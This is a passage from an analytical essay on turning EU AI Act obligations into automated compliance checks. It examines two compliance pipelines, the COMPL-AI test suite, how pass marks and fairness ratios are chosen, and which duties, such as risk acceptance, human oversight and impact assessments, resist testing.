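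The text generator has a clearer problem. It writes marketing copy, and Paul and Nandy themselves call it a limited-risk system under Article 50. Yet only one of its four findings concerns that article: the generated content carried no machine-readable marks. The other three cite Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply to high-risk systems:

- Descriptions of beauty products varied with demographics.
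- The company had not recorded what its extra training text over-represented.
- The safety filter let through 34% of claims that were technically true but misleading.

A company might well want to fix all four issues, but the cited articles don't require it to. The manual auditors reported the same four, so the perfect match is partly due to a shared misreading of which duties apply.

Paul and Nandy say three of the 12 findings could lead to penalties: the chatbot's lack of human oversight, its lack of continuous risk management, and the generator's missing marks. But they use the old August 2026 start date for high-risk duties. Under the amended timetable, only the missing marks could lead to a fine in December 2026.

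### COMPL-AI and model test suites

An earlier project, COMPL-AI, tested language models directly instead of checking how companies build and run them. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released it in October 2024. It divides six broad principles behind the Act, such as transparency and fairness, into 18 technical requirements and links these to existing model test suites. One suite, for example, tests for bias with questions that could lead a model to rely on a stereotype. None of the 12 models tested did well on everything, and they were particularly weak in robustness, safety and fairness.

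With this approach, outsiders can run many of the tests without seeing the company's files. They can also compare models from different providers, which neither of the 2026 pipelines attempts. But COMPL-AI gives scores from 0 to 1, and the Act doesn't set a passing score. Also, most of the Act's detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, and the same language model could be part of a CV screener or a recipe assistant. A fairness score for the model can't show whether the CV screener treats applicants fairly.

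The European Commission welcomed COMPL-AI as a first step towards turning the Act into technical requirements. But it is not a harmonised standard, so a good score gives no presumption of conformity. The original version also predates the Code of Practice for general-purpose models and the 2026 amendment. Some of its test suites are out of date too. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, no longer separates the best models. CIS handles outdated rules, such as those for passwords, by publishing new versions of the CIS Benchmarks.

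### No common set of rules

The two pipelines already work much like SCAP. They keep rules separate from the software that runs them, link each rule to its source, and save results in a form that other programs can read. In some ways they go further, because they call for the reason behind a threshold and can stop a release when a check fails.

Working pipelines have no agreed list of rules to run. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues test this with a ratio between two groups' outcomes, while Paul and Nandy use eight features of generated text. A credit score and a chatbot's answer need different tests, but even two companies selling similar credit models can choose different metrics, groups and pass marks, and both can report that they passed the bias check for Article 10. A buyer would have to read both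 rule files to find out which test was easier.

CIS and ComplianceAsCode each have many contributors maintaining a shared set of rules. The AI Act pipelines come from two small teams, and both papers still give August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, although an amendment has changed that date. Anyone who copied it into a rule would have to notice the change and correct the rule themselves.

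Cilla Ugarte and colleagues suggest that Europe's standards bodies could publish executable rules alongside the text of prEN 18286, a draft standard for the Act. FedRAMP already does something similar, publishing its 2026 rules in JSON as well as ordinary text, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). Each rule has its own identifier and a dated list of changes, so a company's software can detect a changed rule before running the old check again.

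## Where do the pass marks come from when the law gives no number?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases". Neither article gives a number, but a program needs one to return a pass or a fail. At present, the provider of the system being tested usually chooses it.

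### What "appropriate" means in Article 15

Article 8 of the Act gives some help by requiring providers to consider the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also connects the required level with acceptable residual risk, the risk that remains after the provider has put safeguards in place. An error rate that is acceptable in a tool for shortlisting job applicants may be far too high in one that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first.

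Other words in Article 15 make the standard less clear. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which taken literally means the best resilience anyone can achieve. An "appropriate" level could be well below that. Systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but as Nolte and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't define the word, so it's unclear whether a system that scores 0.92 at release and 0.89 a year later is consistent.

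Providers also choose their own metrics, so they can pick one that makes the system look good. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the robustness provisions insufficiently specified despite the work on standards. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) still includes this question in its checklist for providers: "To what numerical threshold does the appropriate level of robustness correspond?"

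Article 10 is a little more specific, covering biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. But it sets no maximum gap between groups.

### Three choices behind one number

To turn "appropriate accuracy" into a check, somebody has to decide what to measure, how to calculate it and what result is good enough. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly separates a robustness metric from an acceptance criterion, the condition the result must meet. The calculation must be specified separately because two people can agree on the metric and the threshold and still get different answers.

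The credit-scoring run in the OSCAL paper shows how a reasonable-looking threshold can fail. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues required an accuracy of at least 0.70 on the German Credit dataset, in which 700 of the 1,000 people are good risks. A program that labels everyone a good risk is right 70% of the time, so it would pass on any data with that mix. It would also pass the fairness check that follows training, because it would approve men and women at the same rate.

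No bank would want this program, because approving everyone would lose 5.5% of the money lent if, as Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data* assumes, a good loan earns a 35% profit and a bad one is a total loss. An accuracy threshold of 0.75 would exclude the program, but changing the metric would probably help more. Accuracy treats rejecting a good customer and making a loan that goes unpaid as equally serious mistakes, although the unpaid loan loses the bank more money.

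### A formula for "appropriate" robustness

In Governance-as-Code, the pipeline for generative AI, Paul and Nandy calculate the threshold for robustness from three declared numbers:

required rate = max(floor, claimed baseline − tolerated loss)

The rate is the share of tests, such as attempted attacks, that the system withstands. The claimed baseline is the rate in the provider's technical documentation, and the tolerated loss is how far the system's measured rate may fall below that baseline. The floor is a minimum for the field, which the provider takes from a published model test suite or, once one exists, a harmonised standard.

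Suppose the floor is 0.85 and the tolerated loss is 0.05. Two providers have systems that both score 0.86, but they have claimed different baselines:

| Claimed baseline | Baseline minus tolerated loss | Required rate | Outcome at 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | Fail |
| 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 | Pass |

A provider that claims less gets an easier test, though any claim of 0.90 or below leads to the same required rate of 0.85. A cautious provider might therefore document 0.90 even if its system had scored 0.95. Providers also have some reason to claim more, because the level of robustness has to appear in the instructions for use, where customers can compare it with a competitor's.

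The pipeline then checks that the required rate is at least as high as the floor. A rate calculated by the formula always passes, because the formula takes the larger of the floor and another number. The check could catch a threshold typed in by hand that was below the floor, but not a floor that was too low.

The floor is therefore the most important number, and it is hard to derive. Paul and Nandy suggest HELM, a large model test suite, but it produces scores without pass marks, and they note that the scores vary widely between types of task. A provider would still have to choose the relevant tasks and decide whether "state of the art" means matching the best model or an average one. The resulting floor would also go out of date as models improved.

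Paul and Nandy's chatbot resisted 92% of attempts to obtain prohibited advice and 77% of attempts to extract its hidden instructions. They count both results as failures but don't report the required rate or the three numbers behind it. With the illustrative numbers above, the 92% would have passed. Readers can't contest the threshold without seeing it, even though the method's main advantage is supposed to be that every threshold is declared.

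With 200 attacks, the number Paul and Nandy used, a measured rate of 0.86 also has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, even if the attacks are a fair sample of what the system will face. That margin is larger than the gap between the two required rates in the table.

These are all attacks, which Article 15 treats under cybersecurity, so a chatbot could pass without anyone having tested how it handles spelling mistakes or a missing document.

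### What the gender ratio actually measured

The OSCAL paper gives a gender ratio of 0.818 in its table, but the rates in its text give 0.787. The two ratios have different causes. Two other papers on the dataset confirm that the rates in the text are rates of bad credit. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) gives the same percentages for "bad customers", and *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) reports them as default rates. The ratio of favourable outcomes implied by these rates is therefore about 0.90.

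The 0.818 seems to come from a different comparison altogether. In Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle*, a tutorial for the software used in the paper, the "gender" check points to a column called "Personal status and sex". This column has four categories that combine sex with marital status. From the percentages that Penn State gives, the share of good risks can be worked out for each:

| Category | Good risks | Share |
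|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 of 50 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 201 of 310 | 64.8% |
| 3 | 402 of 548 | 73.4% |
| 4 | 67 of 92 | 72.8% |

Dividing the lowest share by the highest gives 0.818, and *Group Fairness Metrics* describes this as a normal way to compare more than two groups. But Penn State's list labels categories 1 and 3 as divorced men and married or widowed men, so the "gender" check probably compared men with men.

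A better formula wouldn't have helped, because the column doesn't record sex reliably. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, explains that single men share a code with women who are not single. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that mistakes in the original documentation led users to think they could recover sex from the column. So the 310 "women" may include many men, and the ratio of 0.90 isn't a reliable measure of gender bias either.

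The failed age check has a similar problem. The tutorial runs the check on age in years, so the software may have treated every year of age as a separate group. A handful of people could then decide the result. For example, the ratio would be 0.286 if two out of seven people of one age were good risks and everyone of another age was. If the data is instead split into people aged 25 or under and everyone older, 57.9% of the younger group and 72.8% of the older group are good risks. The ratio is then about 0.80, well above the pass mark of 0.50. An age gap remains, but it is much smaller than 0.286 suggests.

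### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The pass mark of 0.80 comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 21 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the pass mark.

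The ratio doesn't decide a case even in the United States. Hurlin and colleagues explain that a lender accused of disparate impact can still defend a practice by showing it is a business necessity. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise AI researchers for treating one part of this area of law as a general measure of fairness.

EU equality law sets no 80% threshold. An apparently neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has an objective justification. Depending on the lender's reasons for the gap, a ratio of 0.85 could therefore be unlawful and a ratio of 0.75 lawful. The American threshold may be useful to a European bank as a warning, but meeting it is not evidence that the bank has complied with EU law.

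The four-fifths rule is also an odd choice for this dataset because it compares selection rates, and everyone in the German data received a loan. The dataset records who repaid. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the dataset also contains a far higher share of bad loans than the bank had. This exaggerates the gap. If 5% of the loans had gone bad instead of 30%, with the same pattern between the groups, the ratio would have been about 0.98.

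Hurlin and colleagues propose replacing rules of thumb like the four-fifths rule with formal statistical tests. A simple test of the German figures shows that if the two groups had equal rates, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. So the data passes the four-fifths rule but fails a conventional 5% significance test. With a tenth as many people and the same percentages, it would pass both. A statistical test is better at separating a real gap from chance, but it can't establish how big a gap the law allows.

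Choosing a different metric might not settle the matter either. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, some mathematically incompatible, and Hurlin and colleagues find no consensus on which to prefer. For instance, if two groups repay at different rates, even a model that predicts every repayment correctly will approve them at different rates.

### Two meanings of a "5% deviation"

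A pass mark can be vague even when it includes numbers. The company in Paul and Nandy's case study reviewed 50 of its chatbot's 12,000 daily answers. The pipeline calculated how many answers the company should review to "detect a 5% quality deviation at 95% confidence" and found that 50 was far too few. Paul and Nandy don't give the required number, and the quoted phrase has at least two reasonable readings.

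It could mean that if 5% of the answers are faulty, the reviewers should have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault. The chance of seeing none in n answers is 0.95ⁿ, so the sample must satisfy:

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n = 59

Or it could mean that the reviewers should be able to estimate the fault rate to within five percentage points, 95% of the time. The standard formula, which allows for any fault rate, gives:

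n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

On the 59-answer reading, the company's 50 answers were nearly enough, since they give a 92% chance of seeing at least one fault. On the other reading, it needed about 385, almost eight times as many. "Far too few" suggests the larger number, but an auditor shouldn't have to guess which reading applies.

The period matters as well. At 50 answers a day, the company would need eight days to review 385. That might be soon enough for a chatbot that rarely changes, but not for one whose documents change every week.

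Both calculations assume that the sample is random and that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only four out of five, the required sample rises from 59 to 74. Somebody also has to decide whether 5% is the right deviation rate to test for. For this chatbot, 5% means 600 faulty answers a day in a regulated field. Article 14 requires effective human oversight but doesn't specify any of this.

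### Eight proxies for biased framing

A credit model approves or rejects people, so its outcomes are easy to count. A chatbot could give two people the same facts and still encourage one and discourage the other. Paul and Nandy call this framing bias, and since nobody can measure it directly, they use eight proxies:

| Feature of the answer | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Attitude of the advice | How positive or negative it sounds |
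| Framing of risk | Words about caution compared with words about opportunity |
| Certainty | How often hedging words appear |
| Strength of the recommendation | Number of direct instructions |
| Reading level | A standard formula based on word and sentence length |
| Density of claims | Assertions per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Qualifications | Frequency of disclaimers and refusals |
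| Use of figures | How many explicit numbers it offers |

The test sends the chatbot the same request many times, changing one detail about the user, such as age, income, nationality or apparent gender. It then checks eight features of the replies for statistically significant differences, with a correction because running eight comparisons makes a false alarm more likely. The system passes only if none of the eight differs significantly.

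The proxies measure style more than substance. If the chatbot recommended a cheap loan to men and an expensive one to women, in equally confident language and with the same number of figures, all eight features could match. Changing one detail at a time could also miss a bias that affects only a narrower group, such as older women or poor applicants from one region. Paul and Nandy accept that the proxies are a simplification and will miss biases they don't measure.

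The test can also fail a chatbot for good advice. Someone close to retirement should often hear more about investment risk than someone aged 25. In the case study, the framing of risk was one of the two features that varied most with the user's apparent demographics, but Paul and Nandy don't report which demographic details caused the difference. If age did, some of the difference may have been appropriate.

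A more practical weakness is that a provider can improve its chances of passing by testing less. If a chatbot refuses 20% of requests from one group and 10% from another, the difference is significant with 250 requests per group, even after the correction, but not with 50, so the chatbot passes the smaller test. The rule should therefore fix the number of requests in advance, or require the provider to show that any difference is smaller than a stated limit, which is harder to do with a small test.

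### Can a provider set its own exam?

Paul and Nandy defend this approach by arguing that somebody has to choose the numbers anyway. An auditor who reads a provider's documents and judges its system's robustness "appropriate" has also applied a threshold, but nobody else can see it. A declared number comes with a source and a reason, so a regulator or customer can challenge it, and changing it means editing one line.

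The gender ratio is quite good evidence for this view. An outsider can trace the figure of 0.818 to a column about marital status because the software, its tutorials and the dataset are public. Nobody could have done that if the company had only written that it had examined the data for gender bias and found no problem.

A commercial provider's rule files and data will mostly be private. For most Annex III systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the first outsider to look at the pass mark may be an authority investigating a complaint. By then, the provider will have chosen the metric, the data, the calculation and the pass mark itself, possibly after seeing the results.

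Splitting the work within the company helps only a little. In Venturalitica's *Level 1*, a compliance officer sets the threshold and an engineer connects it to the data. The tutorial warns engineers against lowering a threshold just to get a pass, but both people work for the same employer. The gender check also went wrong in the engineer's part of the work, where a strict compliance officer might never have looked. The OSCAL paper proposes a field for justifying each threshold, but the tutorials' policy files omit it, so they don't explain why the allowed gap is much larger for age (0.50) than for gender (0.80).

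The software allows other shortcuts. According to Venturalitica's *API Reference*, users can supply results they calculated elsewhere, in which case the program only compares two numbers that the provider entered. It also skips a check if it can't find the data or calculate the metric, unless it is in strict mode, which turns on automatically in the pipelines companies use to build and release software.

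The objection seems stronger than the defence as long as providers choose the threshold. Declaring a threshold makes a bad choice easier to find, but only for people who have access to the file and a reason to open it. CIS avoids much of this problem because computer owners don't write the recommendation for minimum password length.

As a compromise, a standards body could set limits for robustness like the 10 and 30 minutes in SCAP's account lockout rule. It would publish the metric, the calculation and a permitted range for each type of system. Providers would choose a value within the range, justify it, and record it with a date before running the test. A provider could still argue for a pass mark of 0.85 instead of 0.87, but it couldn't choose 0.60 after seeing its system score 0.62.

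## Which obligations resist reduction to a test?

Duties in the AI Act are harder to test when they depend on something a program cannot observe, such as what a recruiter understands or why a company built a product. "Appropriate" accuracy is easier to test because a provider can choose a metric and a pass mark, though it may choose them badly.

Much of the difficulty comes from open-textured terms. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux et al., 2024) illustrates these with two traffic laws. A speed limit of 100 km/h defines in advance who breaks it. A law that tells people to drive safely requires someone to judge each case, because 90 km/h may be safe on a dry road and reckless in fog.

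Open-textured terms are common. The researchers asked 20 law students, working in pairs, to mark them in four European legal texts, including the GDPR. The students' list flagged 65% of the GDPR's clauses, and an earlier list by a group of four flagged 61%. The students often disagreed about which words to include. Their agreement averaged 0.24 before they saw their partners' choices and 0.70 afterwards, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. Their final list includes "month", which can mean anything from 28 to 31 days, so an open-textured word doesn't always prevent a useful check.

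### Acceptable risk and foreseeable misuse

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't say who should judge. For a CV-screening tool, the provider's record of one such judgement might look like this:

```
risk:        Ranks applicants with career breaks too low
measure:     Employment gaps removed from the scoring
remaining:   Gaps still reduce total years of experience
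acceptable:  Yes
reason:      A recruiter reads every application
decided by:  Head of product, 3 February 2028
```

A program can confirm that every listed risk has an entry like this and that somebody signed it after the last change to the system, but not whether the head of product was right. The stated reason is weak if each recruiter has to read 400 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each.

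Companies often score risks by multiplying likelihood by severity, each from 1 to 5, and a program could compare the result with a limit. But a limit of 6 would accept both a frequent fault that slightly lowers applicants' scores (5 × 1) and a rare fault that excludes every blind applicant (1 × 5), because each has a risk score of 5.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues include a field in their OSCAL rules for the criterion that makes a remaining risk acceptable. In their gender-bias example, the criterion is a ratio of at least 0.80 after mitigation, the same as the test's threshold. The field therefore repeats the test and contains no reason why the remaining gap is acceptable. Buscemi and colleagues list nine methods for verifying risk management, and none of them checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

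Article 9 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses that the provider didn't intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour. A program can check that the provider's list of misuses isn't empty and that each entry has a test, but no test can show that the list is complete. Suppose the provider of the CV tool lists applicants who hide keywords in white text, but forgets managers who use the scores to decide whom to dismiss. The tool could then pass every test without being tested for the second misuse.

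Two independent teams could at least estimate how many misuses are missing, using a method biologists use to count animals. If one team lists 20 misuses, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious misuses. It also doesn't identify the missing ones.

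Paul and Nandy raise a further problem, which is that generative models can gain abilities nobody predicted before training. A provider cannot list the risks of an ability it doesn't know about. Their pipeline looks for new abilities every month, but it can find only those its probes cover. The Act doesn't require providers to list risks they couldn't have foreseen, but they must evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring after sale. A more useful check might therefore be whether somebody reviewed the list after each complaint or incident.

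### Will a person use the stop button?

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, including by halting them with a "stop" button or something similar. A program can trigger the button in a test environment and measure how long the system takes to stop, but it cannot establish whether the person in charge will notice a problem and press it.

All seven of Buscemi and colleagues' methods for verifying human oversight are controls rather than tests of how the system behaves. Paul and Nandy's pipeline compares reviewers' capacity with the number of cases waiting for them. This can show that reviewers have enough time, but not that they use it well.

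The hardest part of Article 14 to test is the requirement that providers enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that awareness is an internal state. Courts do establish internal states, such as intent in criminal cases, but one decision is rarely enough to show bias. A recruiter who accepts a bad recommendation may have considered it carefully and agreed.

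Simple checks for automation bias are easy to write, but a careless recruiter could pass all of these:

| Check | Who could pass it |
|---|---|
| The recruiter completed a course on automation bias | Someone who clicked through the slides |
| The screen shows a warning | Someone who stopped noticing it months ago |
| Each review lasts at least 30 seconds | Someone who opens an application and makes coffee |
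| The recruiter overrides at least 2% of recommendations | Someone who overrides them at random |

Many providers will probably choose the on-screen warning. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as merely a requirement to notify people, which they argue would not be enough because Article 14 requires effective oversight. They also warn that providers may have an incentive to encourage too many overrides, which can also harm applicants. A minimum override rate would add to that incentive.

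An experiment would be much better evidence. The provider could plant bad recommendations and compare recruiters who see them with recruiters who work alone. If the first group chooses the wrong candidate 60% of the time and the second group 20%, the tool is probably causing the difference. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experiments on a particular oversight arrangement could become the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

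The results of even a good experiment may not hold in the workplace. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the employer controls the workload and most of the training. Rested volunteers in the provider's office may catch errors that a tired recruiter would miss.

It can also be unclear what a correct override would be. In Laux and Ruschemeier's example, a provider adopts the four-fifths rule as its fairness limit. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews, so it fails because the ratio of the two rates is 75%, below the required 80%. One more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably conclude that the selection was fair even though it failed the provider's limit. If nobody can say which decision was right, it is hard to prove that bias led to the wrong one.

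Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only currently viable way to prove automation bias. An expert could examine the information given to the overseers, or check the time stamps for suspiciously fast decisions. Automated checks can help by confirming that the time stamps and the original recommendations still exist when an expert needs them.

### Instructions that deployers can understand

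Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear" information that deployers can understand. These qualities can conflict, since adding every known limitation makes the instructions more complete but less concise.

Buscemi and colleagues check this duty by confirming that the instructions explain technical terms in plain language. A program could look for a glossary or apply a reading-level formula, but neither would check whether the instructions are true. For example, "Scores above 70 are always reliable" would get an excellent reading score even though it is almost certainly false.

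The provider could instead test the readers by giving the instructions to 20 personnel managers and asking them when to ignore a score, or which applicants the tool handles badly. This would measure understanding quite directly. Somebody would still have to choose the questions, the pass mark and the managers, and managers recruited from technology companies would probably score higher than the provider's ordinary customers.

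### Quality management

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system that "ensures compliance with this Regulation". The article lists 13 elements, including procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reporting. A program can confirm that a document exists for each.

An automated check can sometimes also show whether people follow the procedures. If a company's procedure requires two people to approve every release, the release records will show whether they did. But the company can make this check easier to pass by requiring only one approval, just as it can make a robustness test easier to pass by claiming less in its documentation.

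The word "ensures" creates a more basic problem, because fully testing whether a quality system ensures compliance with the Act would require testing compliance with all the other articles. Paul and Nandy's pipeline, like the OSCAL one, leaves out Article 17, which they describe as a matter of process. That is reasonable for software that tests models, but it means the pipeline doesn't check the duty that is supposed to ensure compliance with the rest of the Act.

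### Impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment has six parts, including who the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, and what the deployer will do if that happens.

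A form can cover all six parts of the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires the AI Office to develop a questionnaire template, including through an automated tool. A program can then confirm that the deployer has filled in every part and notified the authority.

Software might also be able to check some of the reasoning. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on formally verified law, argues that even open-textured analysis can have a machine-verifiable structure. For example, a program could check that an assessment discusses every affected right and that each conclusion follows from the previous steps. If a city council uses a CV-screening tool, the program could report that the council's assessment never mentions disabled applicants.

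A program that checks whether an assessment has every required part would catch careless omissions, but only if someone had first specified which rights mattered. It wouldn't catch bad judgement. A council could write that it had considered disabled applicants and decided that a faster process was worth the harm to them, and its assessment would still pass the check.

Buscemi and colleagues test Article 27 by assessing whether the system's design respects fundamental rights. This misses much of the duty, which concerns how a particular deployer uses the system. The same tool for ranking applicants could have very different effects in a council that interviews most of them and in one that interviews only the top 5%.

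### Prohibitions that turn on purpose or effect

Unlike the high-risk duties, the prohibitions in Article 5 already apply. One bans manipulative or deceptive techniques used "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

An experiment can measure part of the effect. Suppose a shopping chatbot invents deadlines, and the company shows them to a random half of its customers. If 12% of that half buy, compared with 8% of the others, the false deadlines probably caused the difference. But the result doesn't show that the customers could no longer make an informed decision, or that they suffered significant harm. The company's objective is even harder to test. Its emails might reveal a plan to mislead people, but a company with such a plan may never have written it down.

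Whether the Act allows a piece of software sometimes depends on its purpose. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A scanner could find emotion-recognition software on an employer's computers, but the check would have to rely on the employer's statement of why the software was there.

The new ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material looks easier to test, but trying to make an image generator produce a prohibited image can't settle whether its safeguards were "reasonable and adequate", as the ban requires. One success would show that the generator can produce such an image, but failures are weaker evidence. After 1,000 failed attempts that resembled real use, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 images in a million such attempts. Direct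 tests for child sexual abuse material also pose a legal problem, because producing it is a crime in many countries.

### Three partial substitutes for a full test

When a program cannot fully test a duty, it can still check that a document exists, measure a proxy or record a named person's judgement, but none of these covers the whole duty.

Checking that a document exists is the easiest and most reliable of the three. It prevents a company from forgetting a duty altogether, which is useful in a law with so many. But it doesn't measure quality, so it could pass a template with "not applicable" in every box and fail a thorough assessment that uses different headings.

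A proxy gives more information, because it measures something about the system or its users. The time a recruiter spends on each application is a proxy for attention, and a reading-level score is a proxy for clarity. Proxies miss part of what they stand for. They can also become less accurate once people know about them, because it is often easier to improve the number than the thing it stands for. For example, a recruiter can learn to wait 30 seconds before clicking "approve" without paying more attention to the application.

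A signed judgement leaves the legal question unchanged. A named person decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the program records the answer, the reasons and the date. This gives an authority somebody to question, and people may think harder before signing. But it doesn't test whether the decision was good. The person may lack the necessary knowledge or be under pressure from a manager to release the product. If the software fills in "acceptable" by default, automation bias could also affect the judgement that is supposed to control the risk.

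A rule on human oversight could require a written procedure, a trial with planted errors, and a signed decision that the trial's results are good enough for the workplace where the system is used. The compliance report should show the three results separately, because a single "pass" would hide that the signed decision is a person's judgment.

### Sorting the main duties

The tables below use three labels. "Testable" means a program can decide the main point from records, once people have entered the facts it needs. "Partly testable" means a program can measure something relevant, but a person has to judge the rest. "Existence only" means a program can confirm little more than that a document or decision exists.

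The author did this sorting, and no authority or standards body has approved it. The law students often disagreed about single words, so other people would probably sort several entries differently.

For high-risk systems:

| Duty | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep documents for ten years (Article 18) | Testable | Files and deletion dates are easy to inspect |
| Keep logs for at least six months (19, 26) | Testable | The minimum is a number, though people must enter any longer period |
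| Register the system (49) | Testable | The registration date is either before the market date or not |
| Govern data (10) | Partly testable | A program can compare groups, but "sufficiently representative" depends on the use |
| Log events automatically (12) | Partly testable | A program can see what the system logs, but not whether it is enough to trace a problem |
| Provide clear instructions (13) | Partly testable | Trials can measure readers' understanding, but people choose the questions |
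| Allow human oversight (14) | Partly testable | The stop button is testable, but awareness isn't |
| Reach appropriate accuracy and robustness (15) | Partly testable | Performance is measurable, but the law gives no pass mark |
| Run a quality management system (17) | Partly testable | Records show whether staff follow some procedures, but not whether the procedures are good |
| Monitor the system after sale (72) | Partly testable | A program can confirm that data arrives, but not that it would reveal a new problem |
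| Report serious incidents (73) | Partly testable | The outer deadlines are numbers, but "immediately" isn't |
| Identify risks and judge them acceptable (9) | Existence only | No test shows that the list is complete or the judgement right |
| Write technical documentation (11) | Existence only | A program can find the headings, but an expert must assess most of the content |
| Assign competent overseers (26) | Existence only | Records show names and courses, not competence or real authority |
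| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (27) | Existence only | A complete form can contain a bad assessment |

For general-purpose models, the duties in Article 55 apply only to models with systemic risk:

| Duty | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the AI Office of a model above the compute threshold (52) | Partly testable | Training records show when the model crossed it, but the provider may have known earlier that it would |
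| Follow a copyright policy (53) | Partly testable | A program can compare downloads with machine-readable opt-outs, but copyright law covers more than those |
| Evaluate the model (55) | Partly testable | Test results are measurable, but people must decide whether the tests reflect the state of the art |
| Report serious incidents (55) | Partly testable | A program can calculate the delay, but "undue" delay needs judgement |
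| Protect the model against theft and attack (55) | Partly testable | A scanner can check many security settings, but not whether protection is "adequate" |
| Document the model for authorities and customers (53) | Existence only | A program can find the required items, but not confirm most of them |
| Publish a summary of the training data (53) | Existence only | Outsiders cannot compare the summary with data they don't have |
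| Assess and reduce systemic risks (55) | Existence only | The list of risks may be incomplete, as under Article 9 |

All three testable duties concern records. A provider could meet them with a CV-screening tool that rejected every applicant over 50.

Some labels could change. Article 15's accuracy requirement could become testable for CV-screening tools if a harmonised standard gave a metric, a calculation and a pass mark, and the provider chose to follow it. A similar pass mark for the impact on fundamental rights is hard to imagine.

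### Should anyone fix the meaning of a vague word?

Lawmakers often choose open-textured terms on purpose. According to Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, a law may have to cover too many situations to list, or situations that nobody can yet imagine. They also say that vague words make laws easier to write and agree on, because politicians can leave disputes to the courts. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) adds that words such as "reasonable" let judges avoid the unjust results that strict application of a rule might produce.

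On this view, replacing "appropriate" with a number defeats the purpose of the word. If the AI Act had required 90% accuracy in 2024, providers could have stopped there as the technology improved. Under the present wording, a provider must also be able to justify why its system is accurate enough for the intended use. If the law set a number, the provider could cite that number instead, even if its customers had much more at stake than lawmakers had imagined.

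The reply, which Paul and Nandy also give when they defend declared thresholds, is that somebody decides what a vague term means anyway. *Legal Compliance and the Open Texture of Law* (Lanamäki, Viljanen et al., 2025) notes that organisations have to interpret a law before they can design a way to comply with it. *Responsible automatically processable regulation* (Guitton, Mayer et al., 2024) warns that programmers will interpret vague terms as they write the code if nobody deals with those terms deliberately. It gives the example of a traffic law that allows overtaking if there is a "suitable gap". A self-driving car needs an actual distance for each speed and type of weather, so a programmer may end up choosing it.

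One proposal is for several people with different backgrounds to mark the vague parts of a law independently and write down what they think each one means. The group then agrees on a common interpretation and documents it. If they cannot agree, the software should implement all the interpretations and notify users that the interpretations differ.

Running a strict and a lenient version of the check would work well for an employer's duty to keep logs "under their control". The strict version could count every log the employer can download, and the lenient version only those whose deletion period the employer sets. An employer that passes both doesn't need to settle what "under their control" means. If it passes only the lenient version, the interpretation changes the result, and the employer should ask a lawyer or keep the extra logs.

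The proposal works less well for "acceptable" risk, because there is no short list of interpretations to program. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* argues that open-textured terms cannot be broken down into well-defined factors. That claim is too sweeping for a phrase like "under their control", but it seems right for Articles 9 and 27. For those articles, the most a rule can do transparently is name the person who decided and publish the reasons.

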